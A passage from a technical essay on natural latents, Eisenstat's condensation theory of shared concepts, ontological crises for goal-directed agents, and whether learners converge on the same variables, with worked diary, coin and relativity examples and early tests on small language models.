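The order can also be read as a claim about which concepts are more basic. Suppose that a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone who thinks in terms of number and grueness will usually find them dependent. Their XOR gives the colour, which is independent of number. The two-bit proof then puts both number and colour before grueness, provided that neither is evenly split. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that number and colour are more primitive and that grueness is derived from them. The envelope example is consistent with this reading, because three of the numbers are more basic than all ten, regardless of who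 learned them first.

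## What happens to a concept when the model is refined

In the example of number, colour and grueness, the order in a factored space suggested which variables were more basic. In the same order, an exact natural latent comes before the observables that reveal it. No published work seems to join the two theories, but this result and several others about refinement follow from the definitions in a few lines.

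### A natural latent in a factored space

Two neighbours each keep a diary, writing down every day whether it rained and what they had for lunch. A factored space for one day has three factors: the weather (0), the first neighbour's lunch (1) and the second neighbour's lunch (2). The observables X1 and X2 are the two diary entries, and the latent is the weather.

| Variable | History | History once we know the weather |
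|---|---|---|
| Weather | {0} | Empty |
| First diary entry | {0, 1} | {1} |
| Second diary entry | {0, 2} | {2} |

The weather is an exact redund because it can be worked out from either entry alone. Any set of factors that fixes an entry also fixes everything that can be worked out from it, so the history of each entry contains the history of the weather. By the same argument, every exact redund comes before both observables in any factored space, as long as each observable determines the redund at every point of the space, not just with probability 1.

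Once we know the weather, the histories of the two entries have no factor in common. By the fundamental theorem, the entries are then independent given the weather under every distribution that factorizes over the space. This makes the weather a structural natural latent, meaning that it stays natural whatever probabilities the factors have. Even if two agents who use this space disagree about how often it rains and what the neighbours like to eat, any mediator in either agent's model will determine the weather. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, by contrast, requires the agents to agree on the probabilities of the observables.

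The agents must still agree that the factors are independent. Suppose both neighbours eat at the same café, and each orders soup with probability 90% if one cook is working and 10% if the other is. For an agent who thinks the two cooks are equally likely, the two lunches share 0.32 bits of information given the weather, so the weather is no longer a mediator. The agent could add the cook as a fourth factor, but the cook would then be in the histories of both entries.

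The factors that two observables have in common always form a mediator, because once we know them, each observable depends only on factors of its own. In the sealed box, this mediator is the coin in Alice's model and the memory cell in Bob's. Every exact redund is a function of the common factors. But the common factors are a natural latent only if each observable reveals them, which is not the case in either model of the box.

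A natural latent can also leave out some of the common factors. In the earlier example with three coins, coin 1 decides which of coins 2 and 3 Alice flips, and Bob flips the other. If each reports coin 1 along with their own result, the histories of both reports contain all three coins, but coin 1 alone is a natural latent.

### Natural latents that depend on the probabilities

Now let X1 be a coin U1, and let X2 be the XOR of U1 and a second coin, U2. A constant is a natural latent here only if X1 and X2 are independent, which requires that U2 be fair or that U1 always land the same way. If U1 is fair and U2 is 1 only 10% of the time, X2 is the noisy copy from earlier, and no exact natural latent exists. So when U2 is fair, the constant is natural only because U2's probability happens to be exactly 50%.

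A coincidental natural latent can also carry information. Suppose an office keeps a letter and sends out an encrypted copy, with the date written on both. The encryption flips each bit of the letter where the key has a 1. If the key consists of fair random bits, the letter and the copy share only the date, which is an exact natural latent. If a fault makes each of the key's bits 1 only 10% of the time, a letter of 1,000 random bits shares 531 bits of information with its copy in addition to the date. The date is still a redund but no longer a mediator.

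The fundamental theorem implies that an exact mediator is either structural or stops being a mediator under almost every other choice of probabilities. Approximate natural latents are harder to classify, because their redundancy usually depends on the probabilities even if mediation doesn't. The bias is a structural mediator between Carol's two batches of flips, but the second batch reveals the median of the first only because Carol thinks the bias is probably not close to one half. If she were sure that the bias lay between 0.49 and 0.51, the second batch would leave 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, instead of 0.058.

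### Finer latents

In the nineteenth century, chemists found that what people had long called "jade" was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who knows which mineral a stone is made of also knows whether it is jade. In general, if Bob's latent determines Alice's, any refinement of his latent does too. If his latent only approximately determines hers, refining it can reduce the remaining uncertainty about hers but can't increase it.

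But the finer latent may lose other properties. Natural latents over the same observables are unique up to relabelling, so a latent strictly finer than a natural one can't also be natural. In the diaries, the weather together with the first neighbour's lunch is still a mediator, but the second diary doesn't reveal that lunch. Some refinements aren't even mediators. If the latent consists of the weather and whether the neighbours had the same lunch, then given the latent, each lunch is evidence about the other.

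A finer latent can still be natural over other observables. Either a stone's density or its chemical composition is enough to identify which kind of jade it is, so the kind of jade may be a good natural latent over those two measurements.

### Finer observables

Suppose a closer look at the diaries shows that each entry also gives the result of that day's football match, which becomes a new factor, R. Each entry still reveals the weather, because extra detail can't remove information already there. But the weather no longer accounts for everything the entries share. If the two teams are equally likely to win and there are no draws, the mediation error rises from 0 to 1 bit.

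The new natural latent is the weather together with the result of the match. It determines the weather, so the old concept remains as one part of the new one.

The old concept can survive even if the finer observables have no natural latent. Suppose each neighbour independently writes down the wrong result 10% of the time. The entries then share 0.32 bits given the weather, but they have no exact natural latent because any combination of recorded results can occur. A latent that makes the full entries independent also makes their weather and lunch parts independent, so it is a mediator for the old observables too. Since a mediator determines every redund, this latent still determines the old concept.

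The approximate bound also holds with the finer observables in place of the old ones. Its two redundancy terms are no larger than before, so the bound can get worse only if the finer observables are still dependent on each other given the new latent.

Losing detail, by contrast, preserves mediation but may break redundancy. For instance, if someone cuts the weather reports out of one diary, a constant is enough to explain what the two diaries still share, but it doesn't determine the weather.

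### A finer space of worlds

Whether an order survives when we refine the space of worlds depends on how we established it. Bob's model of the sealed box puts the first result before the second. Alice's model refines his space, since each of her eight points corresponds to one of his four, but it doesn't put the first result before the second. Bob's order came from one particular factorization and didn't follow from the probabilities.

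By contrast, an order that holds in every model of the observations survives refinement. In the two-bit experiment, the independence of X and Z (the XOR of X and Y) showed that X is before Y. This would still hold if the experimenters also started to record the temperature of the laboratory.

1. A model of the new observations has a map from its worlds to combinations of X, Y and temperature.
2. If we follow this map with one that ignores the temperature, we get a model of the old observations. It has the same worlds and the same factors.
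3. X and Y sort the worlds in the same way in both models, so their histories are the same too.
4. The original proof covered every model of the old observations in which X and Z are structurally independent. It therefore covers this one, and X is still before Y.

This argument uses only Garrabrant's definitions, and it applies to any refinement that leaves the old facts in place.

But new measurements can also show that an old fact was a coincidence. Suppose Z tends to match X when the laboratory is cold and differ from X when the laboratory is hot, and the two effects cancel exactly. X is then independent of Z and of the temperature, but X and Z depend on each other once we know the temperature. No factored space matches all of this, because the composition rule would make X independent of Z and the temperature taken together. We then no longer have the reason for putting X before Y.

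### Regrouped observables

The four lamps form two matching pairs, and dividing them into observables differently could remove the state of one or both pairs from the natural latent. A new theory that divides the world differently may therefore not need an old concept, even if it makes the same predictions as the old theory.

A concept is more likely to survive refinement if it is visible in many places. The state of a pair of lamps stays redundant only if the two lamps are in different observables, which happens half the time if we assign lamps to the observables at random. With a row of 20 matching lamps, a random assignment would put the whole row in one observable only about twice in a million times. In every other case, each observable would still reveal the row's state, so any mediator would determine it. The temperature of a gas is safe for the same reason, since every sizeable region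 of the gas reveals it.

But a new theory won't usually divide the world at random. If it puts every thermometer reading in one observable and every pressure reading in the other, the number of thermometers makes no difference.

### Revised predictions

The refinements so far left the probabilities of the old observables unchanged, but an agent who learns something new will usually revise them. If Bob's latent determines Alice's with probability 1, it still does after they learn any fact to which they gave a positive probability. An approximate translation can become less accurate. Suppose Bob's latent leaves an average of ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and the agents then learn a fact to which they had given probability p. The cases in which the fact is true have weight p in the average, so the uncertainty in those cases can rise to at most ε/p. If ε is 0.001 bits and p is one in a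 thousand, the uncertainty could rise to 1 bit.

The same bound applies to the redundancy error, which explains what goes wrong in the million-bit channel. The agent who trusts the channel assigns probability 2^−50 to the channel being broken. If this agent learns that it is broken, the agent's tiny redundancy error grows by a factor of 2^50, to a million bits.

A reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* expected abrupt changes of this kind, comparing them to phase changes in matter, but wanted them to be rare. They are rare according to the agent's own probabilities. The uncertainty left after seeing the evidence is at most ε when averaged over everything the evidence might be, so the probability that it reaches 100ε is at most 1%. This is less reassuring if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong, because evidence the agent considers very unlikely may then turn up often.

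#### Keeping several theories at once

Keeping two hypotheses separate worked well for the channel, and an agent can prepare for a change of theory in the same way. Suppose there are k candidate theories, each with its own exact natural latent over the same two observables. Let the combined latent record which theory is true and the value of that theory's latent.

- The combined latent is an exact mediator, because the observables are independent once we know both the theory and its latent.
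- Its redundancy error is at most log₂ k bits. Anyone who knows the true theory can read the rest from either observable, so the only uncertainty is about which theory is true.

There are two theories about the channel, so the error is at most 1 bit, whatever probability the agent assigns to the channel working. The exact robustness that *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* describes is impossible for the channel, but this latent is always within 1 bit of it, which is small compared with a million bits.

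The number of added bits grows slowly with the number of theories. Even a thousand theories add at most 10 bits, but that would be far too much for a yes-or-no concept. Nobody can include a theory that no one has thought of yet, which is the case that matters most for the future of science.

### Newtonian concepts in general relativity

Wentworth and Lorell use gravity as their example of a concept that carries over to a new theory, because general relativity has to reproduce Newton's results in the appropriate limit. They don't work through a physical case, so the conditions are worth checking on one.

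Let the observables be the paths of the Earth and Jupiter across the sky over many years, and let the latent be the mass of the Sun. In Newton's theory, if we know the strength of gravity, we can calculate the Sun's mass from the size of a planet's orbit and the time the planet takes to complete it, so the mass is an approximate redund. It isn't an exact mediator, because the planets also pull on each other, but the argument only requires a redund. If the latents of general relativity explain all the dependence between the two paths, they must nearly determine the Sun's mass.

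This assumes that both theories give the same probabilities for the observables, which isn't true for precise measurements. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. This difference takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree, so the two theories almost always predict the same observations for someone who records positions only to the nearest degree.

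The result about finer observables implies that if the latents of general relativity explain the dependence between the precise paths, they also explain the dependence between the rounded ones. They therefore nearly determine any quantity that we can read from each rounded path, such as the Sun's mass to a limited number of digits. This gives "the appropriate limit" an exact meaning. The version of the concept that survives is the one we can read from observations too coarse to tell the theories apart.

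Newton's absolute time survives in the same restricted form. In his theory, all good clocks show the same time, so the time is a redund over any two of them. According to general relativity, a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, unless engineers correct for it. To the nearest microsecond, the two clocks disagree within an hour, so there is no single time that can be read from each of them. But the difference takes about 72 years to reach one second, so people can still talk about "the time" for most everyday purposes.

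Even when a concept survives, the new theory may give it a different role. Someone who uses general relativity can still calculate the Newtonian force on Jupiter from the masses and the distance, but in general relativity that force isn't what makes Jupiter follow its orbit. The translation theorem shows only that one can compute the old variable's value. It doesn't show that the old laws or explanations are still correct.

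A scientist can't check all of these conditions in advance. Data can show whether a quantity is redundant across two parts of the world and whether the current theory predicts those parts well. But nobody can test whether the latents of an unknown future theory will explain all the dependence between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell therefore offer only a "potential way to check" that scientific work is likely to carry over to future theories.

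### Goals that refer to an abandoned ontology

In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a related problem, which he called an ontological crisis. An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, and if the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

Natural latents solve part of this problem. Suppose an agent wants to maximize V(Λ), where Λ is a latent in its old model, and the new model's latent M determines Λ through a function g. The agent can then maximize V(g(M)), which equals V(Λ) in every case to which the agent gives positive probability. For example, many scientists in the eighteenth century thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who wanted a room to stay at 20 degrees could keep this goal after scientists abandoned the theory, because a thermometer anywhere in the room still showed the temperature.

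But a goal about the amount of caloric in the room would have had no such translation. In 1798, Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, which made it hard to believe that the metal contained a fixed amount of any fluid. Similarly, suppose Alice wants the sealed box to pick the brass coin and then learns that Bob's model is right. The coin was never a redund, and nothing in Bob's model determines which coin it would have been. People also care about things that ordinary observations may not reveal, such as whether an animal is in pain, and the theorem gives no guarantee for these.

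Approximate translations create a further difficulty when some mistakes are very harmful, because a bound in bits limits how often a translation can go wrong but not how much is lost when it does. If M leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about Λ, the best guess is wrong at most 1% of the time. But if a wrong guess could make the agent lose 1,000 units of value, the expected loss could still be as high as 10 units.

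The agent's own actions can also break the translation. The temperature is a redund between two thermometers only as long as they agree. If someone holds a candle under one of them, the readings differ, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the goal refers to. Structural natural latents are less vulnerable, because they stay natural under any action that changes only the probabilities of the factors and leaves the factors independent. But the original space of worlds was too small to describe the candle's effect, because it had no worlds in which the thermometers disagree. An agent that pursues a goal in new ways is likely to create situations that its old model didn't include.

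A perfect translation does not settle whether the agent should still want the same thing. A jade collector can always translate "jade" as "jadeite or nephrite". But if the collector loved jade for its rarity, and jadeite turns out to be much rarer than nephrite, they may decide that they only ever wanted jadeite.

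## From one latent to a whole set of concepts: condensation

A natural latent is one variable for one set of observables, whereas people have many concepts that overlap. Suppose a third neighbour starts a diary. All three write down whether it rained and what they had for lunch, but only the first two follow football and record the result of the match. Only the weather can be read from every diary, so it is the largest redund. It isn't a mediator, because the first two diaries also share the match result. The three diaries therefore have no exact natural latent that can be read from each one, even though what they share is simple.

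One could instead look for a natural latent between each pair of diaries. The first two share the weather and the match, while the third shares only the weather with each of them. But the definition doesn't separate the weather from the match within the latent for the first two. The number of groups to examine also grows quickly, with ten observables forming 1,013 groups of two or more.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he presented at a conference in 2025, looks for a whole system of latents at once.

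### Notebooks at an information desk

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests ask questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, ignoring storage space and the work of combining the notebooks into an answer.

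Notebooks with several tags are useful because a guest may ask more than one question. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook for each subject includes its own explanation of differential equations, the clerk has to fetch that explanation twice for a guest who asks about both. Putting the explanation in a separate notebook with both tags avoids this.

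In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latents and the guests ask for the values of observables. The latents tagged for an observable must together determine its value. Latents may also contain information that the observables don't, so a new concept doesn't have to be definable in terms of old ones.

### The cost of an answer

Let Y_A be the latent whose tags are the set of observables A. The cost of a question about a set of observables S is

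cost(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents that have every tag in A and at least one more)

The sum, which Eisenstat calls the conditioned score, covers every A that shares a member with S. It uses conditional entropies because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first doesn't need to repeat what is in the second. A cruder measure, the simple score, adds up the unconditional entropies H(Y_A) and is never smaller than the conditioned score.

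The cost can't be lower than H(X_S), the joint entropy of the observables in the question. This is Shannon's lower bound on the average number of bits that anyone needs to record their values. It applies here for two reasons:

1. The latents that the clerk fetches determine the observables in S, so the joint entropy of these latents is at least H(X_S).
2. By the chain rule, that joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given all the earlier ones. If we take the latents with the most tags first, the earlier ones include everything that the cost conditions on, and possibly more. The joint entropy is therefore at most the cost.

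An organisation whose cost equals this bound for every question is a perfect condensation. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits any excess over the bound into two nonnegative parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains about the fetched latents once we know the observables in the question. The second is the dependence among those latents that the latents with more tags do not explain.

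A perfect condensation must therefore meet two conditions. First, any single observable in a latent's tags determines that latent. Second, each latent is independent of every other latent, except those with only some of its tags, given the latents that have all of its tags and more. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions applied to a hierarchy of latents.

### Four ways to organise three diaries

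Suppose that the weather, the match and the three lunches are independent, and that each has two equally likely values. Each is then worth 1 bit. The table compares four organisations:

- **By topic:** the weather has all three tags, the match has tags for the first two diaries, and each lunch has one tag.
- **Whole diaries:** there is one latent for each complete diary, with one tag.
- **Misfiled match:** this is the same as "by topic", except that the match also has a tag for the third diary.
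- **In sequence:** the first latent is the whole first diary, the second is whatever is new in the second diary, and the third is whatever is new in the third. Each has tags for its own diary and all later ones.

| Diaries in the question | By topic (bits) | Whole diaries | Misfiled match | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
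| First and second | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| First and third | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Second and third | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

When the records are organised by topic, the clerk fetches exactly as many bits as the joint entropy for every question, so this is a perfect condensation. When whole diaries are stored, the clerk fetches too many bits for any question that covers two or more of them, because the weather is fetched repeatedly. Misfiling the match adds one extra bit, and only for guests who want the third diary alone.

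The last column is relevant to a gap in the theorem about natural latents. The theorem guarantees Alice nothing if Bob predicts one observable directly from another without a latent. Condensation treats Bob's method as one more way of organising the information, but an inefficient one, since a clerk has to fetch all 5 bits to answer a question about the third diary.

In general, one would weight each question by how often guests ask it and compare the averages. Here the weights hardly matter, because organising by topic is at least as efficient as any alternative for every question. But if guests only ask for one diary at a time, storing whole diaries is just as efficient. If they always ask for all three, a single notebook with everything in it is also just as efficient. Shared concepts are therefore more efficient only if guests ask a variety of questions.

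### How far two good organisations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to the same observables, and each has a perfect condensation of them. Eisenstat proves that, for any set of observables, Alice's latents tagged with every observable in the set determine Bob's latents tagged with every observable in the set, and vice versa.

The argument can use the earlier theorem that a mediator determines every redund. Take Alice's latents for the weather and the match:

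1. One can read both from the first diary. Bob's latents with the first tag determine that diary, so they also determine the weather and the match.
2. For the same reason, Bob's latents with the second tag determine the weather and the match.
3. These two collections of Bob's latents are independent given the latents they have in common, which are the ones with both tags. The common latents are therefore a mediator between the collections, and the weather and the match are a redund. So the common latents determine the weather and the match.

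For the weather alone, we can repeat the last step with the third diary. This leaves only Bob's latent with all three tags, so that latent must determine the weather.

The theorem doesn't imply that individual latents match. Suppose Bob replaces the match result with a variable that is "yes" if the home team won on a rainy day or lost on a dry one. Anyone who knows the weather can convert this variable into the result, so Bob's condensation is still perfect, but without the weather his variable doesn't determine the result. The two variables sometimes differ in their simple scores. If the home team wins 90% of its matches, the result has an entropy of 0.47 bits and Bob's variable still has 1 bit, so using the result gives a better simple score. As in the two-bit experiment, this difference arises because two variables are independent, here the result and the weather, and it disappears if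 the teams are evenly matched.

#### The error terms

Real organisations are rarely perfect. Let R be one or more of Alice's latents, and choose two groups of observables, S and T, that each nearly determine R. Let Z_S be all of Bob's latents with a tag in S, let Z_T be all those with a tag in T, and let M be the ones that belong to both collections. Then

H(R|M) ≤ H(R|X_S) + H(R|X_T) + I(Z_S;Z_T|M)

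This is the bound for approximate natural latents, with Z_S and Z_T in place of the two observables. Each additional group adds one term of each kind and restricts M to the latents with a tag in every group. Eisenstat's general result, the objectivity theorem, also leaves the choice of groups open.

If neither agent uses more than ε bits above Shannon's bound for any question, every term is at most ε. Bob's corresponding latents then leave at most (2k − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about a concept that k observables share. This limit is 19ε for ten observables and 3ε for two, which is the same as the limit for two natural latents.

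### Where natural latents fit in

Any natural latent Λ can be part of a condensation. We give Λ all the tags and store each observable under its own tag. The number of excess bits used to answer a question about the observables in S is then H(Λ|X_S) plus the dependence that remains among those observables given Λ. The first term is a redundancy error and the second is a mediation error, so if Λ is natural to within ε, the excess is at most 2ε for every question. For two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does.

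With more observables, a perfect condensation contains many natural latents. If we divide some or all of the observables into two groups, the latents that have a tag in each group together form an exact natural latent between the groups. This follows from the two conditions for perfection.

This helps with the four lamps, which had different natural latents depending on how we divided them into two observables. If each lamp is a separate observable, the perfect condensation has one latent for the state of each matching pair. To find the natural latent for any division, we only need to check which pairs it splits. Alice and Bob no longer have to agree on how to group the lamps, as long as they agree on what the individual lamps are.

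To get a single latent for three or more observables, we can collect all the latents with tags for at least two of them. For the diaries, this gives the weather and the match. The collection is a mediator, and we can still recover it after losing any one diary, so it meets the weaker redundancy condition that Wentworth and Lorell used in 2023. It fails the stronger condition because the third diary doesn't mention the match. A collection meets the stronger condition only if every shared latent has tags for the whole set.

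One reader of *Condensation* found its notebooks extremely similar to the version of natural latents that uses program lengths. Both separate the description that observables share from what is left over for each one, but condensation allows every combination of observables to have its own shared description.

### When no organisation is perfect

The sealed box has no exact natural latent, so it has no perfect condensation either. The table shows how far each organisation exceeds Shannon's bound, depending on which variable has both tags.

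| Shared latent | First result only (bits) | Second result only | Both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Alice's coin | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Bob's memory cell | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

The best organisation now depends on how often guests ask each question. Bob's is the best of the three if guests always ask for both results, but having no shared latent is best if all three questions are equally common. Condensation therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Alice and Bob unless they also agree on which questions are worth answering.

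Demski points out that for some distributions no condensation is even approximately perfect. One example is encryption, with a one-bit letter, a fair one-bit key and the encrypted copy. Any two of these are independent, so a latent that can be read from each of two of them separately must be constant. If we store all three separately, a question about all three takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits. If we instead store only the letter and the key, and tag both for the copy, a question about the copy alone takes 2 bits instead of 1. With a 1,000-bit letter and key, the excess is 1,000 bits in either case.

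### Concepts that take many observations to recognise

Perfect condensation also requires each individual observable to reveal all the latents that contribute to it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 60% or a 40% chance of landing heads, and the observables are 1,000 flips of it. Any 500 flips leave less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the coin's bias. But describing a single flip requires describing the bias too, even though knowing the bias hardly helps predict the flip. The description takes 1.97 bits, while the flip's entropy is 1 bit.

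In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes a weaker standard called almost perfect condensation. There must be few latents, and the independence conditions must nearly hold. Each latent must also be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observables in its tags, rather than from each one. His example is a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the biases of the dice.

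Eisenstat expects the latents of two such organisations to match one to one if both are also well-separated, meaning that the tags of any two latents differ by more than a fixed number of observables. If neither is well-separated, each of Alice's latents should still be determined by a small set of Bob's. He says he can prove theorems like these but gives no proofs in the post. He also calls many of the choices in the definition somewhat arbitrary.

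*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that a low cost for every question implies the new recovery and independence conditions. The reverse isn't true in general. For example, the coin meets both conditions if we require 500 flips for recovery, but its cost for single flips is high.

#### Trees, branches and random walks

Other cases are harder. Suppose the observables are the colours at different points in a view of a tree, and the latents are the tree's overall shape and the details of one branch. Counting points isn't enough, because a hundred points crowded together reveal less about the tree's shape than a hundred spread out. Eisenstat suggests requiring that the points come close to every part of the tree. But to keep the branch's details out of the concept of the tree, we must be able to recover the tree's shape from points away from the branch. This is easy when the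 branch is a twig but becomes difficult when it is half the size of the tree.

Eisenstat also considers a random walk, in which someone steps left or right at each moment. One can store the position at a middle moment with tags for the whole walk, then a position near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. Cutting the walk at different moments gives another organisation, which stores different positions. Both satisfy the independence conditions exactly. Eisenstat expects a few positions in one organisation to nearly determine each position in the other.

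I think many ordinary concepts are like this. Two people may divide a coastline into different bays, and neither division is the only right one, but each person can describe the other's bays by combining a few of their own.

### What the choice of questions assumes

According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat avoids the term "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes some concepts on them. He uses "given variables" instead, which Demski prefers to think of as the questions someone cares about. Eisenstat also considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a single correct way to represent the world. He is more interested in what different agents have in common. Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, since it also picks out one correct set of latents when its conditions hold.

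*Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski's second discussion, describes the aim as making information locally relevant. For example, the date of birth on an identity card is enough to work out a person's age, but judging the mood of a party requires many separate clues. The tags work like a library's card catalogue, where readers find out which books to fetch.

Demski suggests there that two agents need only agree that the given variables exist, not on every question about them. The theorem also requires them to agree on the probabilities, because it compares two ways of organising a single probability distribution. If they disagree, they face the same difficulties as with natural latents.

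Demski also finds the rules of the information desk hard to justify, except by their results. A guest who wants the capitals of France and Germany could count as asking one longer question. And if a clerk could use a cleverer rule than fetching every matching notebook, the most efficient method would be to store a separate compressed answer to each possible request, with no need for shared concepts. He suggests penalizing storage as well, which would again discourage duplicating information, but he doesn't develop such a theory.

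One reader of the first discussion doubted that the theory would model latents well if the best organisation were one notebook per question. Demski replied that the best organisation is usually different and contains the latents one would want to write down. In another comment, a reader claimed that one notebook per question is always "perfect". This is wrong in the diary example when guests can ask for two diaries at once, since whole diaries take 6 bits and 4 are enough.

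A third reader found a flaw in the definitions. An observable that never varies adds no information, but the definitions don't count a model with such an observable added as equivalent to the original, because the two have different numbers of observables. The reader suggested excluding constant observables, which would be a simple fix.

A reader raised a broader objection about the theory's value for understanding AI systems. Demski argued that the theorem is some evidence that different minds would represent the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. The reader replied that doubtful assumptions can narrow a theorem's scope in ways that are easy to miss, and that theories like this ignore how much computation is required. Demski had already listed the neglect of computation as a weakness. The point about assumptions is also fair, since the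 conditions fail in simple cases such as the sealed box and the encrypted letter.

#### Single coin flips

Condensation also has a version based on strings of text instead of probabilities, but it handles a coin of unknown bias poorly. Recording one flip takes at least one binary digit, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record and there is no reason to have a latent for it. Treating many flips as a single observable solves the problem, but Demski considers this a blemish, because the theory is supposed to keep information in small pieces. He would rather allow symbols of different lengths, so that a symbol with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Recording which of three equally likely kinds of weather occurred would then take 1.58 bits, and recording a very probable flip would take almost none. He has not fully worked out this version.

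### First tests on language models

Eisenstat's theory lets us compare organisations but gives no procedure for finding good ones. In *Elementary condensation*, Jan Kirchner (2026) applied the theory's cost measure to small language models. The observables were tokens (words or other short pieces of text) at fixed positions. He used three methods to extract features from each model's internal activity and turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept. He tagged each concept with the positions whose tokens were correlated with it. He measured how many bits the concepts saved compared with storing each token separately.

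The methods were a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation; and random directions as a control.

- **Artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts.** The autoencoder achieved 86% of the greatest possible saving. It did best when each feature was active 15% of the time, which was the true frequency of the concepts.
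- **Openings of children's stories.** The autoencoder again came first, by a smaller margin. Its most useful feature detected "once upon a time there was a".
- **Lists in which the first word appears again at the end.** The shared concept was which of 50 words had been repeated, and principal component analysis did best.

The last result makes sense because the autoencoder had only four concepts available and used each to detect a single word. If the words are equally likely, four such detectors provide about 0.56 bits of information about the word, while four broader features, each active for a fifth of the words, can provide up to 2.9 bits. The cost is therefore lower for whichever method suits the structure of the concept, and the autoencoder had split one 50-way concept into many small ones.

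On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner attributes this to his use of token positions as observables, since the fifth token of one passage has little in common with the fifth token of another. He suggests using grammatical units, such as noun phrases, instead. This might also reduce the number of possible tag sets, which is more than 10^15 for 50 tokens. He did not test the agreement theorem, for example by checking whether two autoencoders with different random starting points find the same concepts with the same tags.

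## Whether learners converge on the same variables

The translation theorem shows that Alice's natural latent can be expressed in Bob's model, but not that Bob's model will use it. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that it will. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one part of the world from another, with limited bandwidth somewhere along the way, should tend to use the latent as an intermediate step. Second, a natural latent is the largest redund, so a system that has to reason well even when individual inputs are unreliable should tend to keep track of it.

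### Limited bandwidth

The bandwidth argument becomes a proof in a simple case. Suppose a sender sees X1 and passes a message to a receiver, who has to predict X2 as well as if they had seen X1. Suppose also that the observables have an exact natural latent.

1. The message must preserve everything that X1 reveals about X2. The observables are then independent given the message, so the message is a mediator.
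2. A mediator determines every redund, so the message determines the natural latent and has at least as much entropy.
3. The natural latent is itself an adequate message. The adequate message with the least entropy is therefore the natural latent, up to relabelling.

In the four-by-four table, X1 has 2 bits of entropy, but a sender who sees X1 needs to send only the 1-bit label "low" or "high" to a receiver who predicts X2. The same label is the best message when X1 and X2 swap roles. Without a natural latent, the two directions can require different messages. In the sealed box, the best message is the first result in one direction and the second result in the other, and Alice's coin is not the best message in either.

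The proof requires the channel to have just enough capacity. If it can carry 2 bits, the sender can pass on X1. If it is too narrow, the sender has to leave something out. Suppose two observables share 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the channel can carry only 5 bits. The sender can choose five of the facts in 15,504 ways, all of which give the receiver the same amount of information. Two systems with equally narrow channels could therefore pass on entirely different facts.

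It is also hard to tell how narrow the channels in a real network are. A layer of 100 artificial neurons that each store a 16-bit number could in principle carry 1,600 bits, far more than most concepts need.

Some experimental evidence suggests that bottlenecks matter. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks that predict the next step of various dynamical systems. A network with a narrow layer generalized well, while one without a narrow layer fitted its training data but failed on rotated versions of the same systems and on unseen systems. The experiment did not test whether the variables in the narrow layer were natural latents.

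### Unreliable inputs

The robustness argument also has a simple exact version. Suppose a system has two sensors, X1 and X2, and must give the same answer whichever one fails. Its answer must then be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which makes it a redund. If a natural latent exists, it determines the answer.

But few systems have to meet such a strict requirement. People judge depth partly by comparing the images from their two eyes. Neither eye can make this comparison alone, so the result is not a redund. People lose it when they close one eye, but it is still useful while both are open. So a system can have good reason to track variables that aren't redundant, even if robustness also gives it a reason to track those that are.

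A general proof of convergence would need at least three more things. First, it would have to define what it means for a network to represent a variable. Being able to compute the variable from the network's activity is too weak a test, because one can already compute any redund from the raw input. Second, it would need a task and a way of scoring solutions for which the natural latent is the best choice. Third, it would have to show that training finds this solution or one close to it.

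### What agents must know to adapt

Several theorems start from an agent's performance and derive what it must know. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment and then makes a decision. The agent's payoff depends on both the decision and the environment. They assume that the decision doesn't change the environment and that the environment's variables include all common causes.

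The agent must do well after any local intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and after any random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which mixture has been applied. For almost all tasks of this kind in which the best decision depends on the environment, the agent's optimal decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff.

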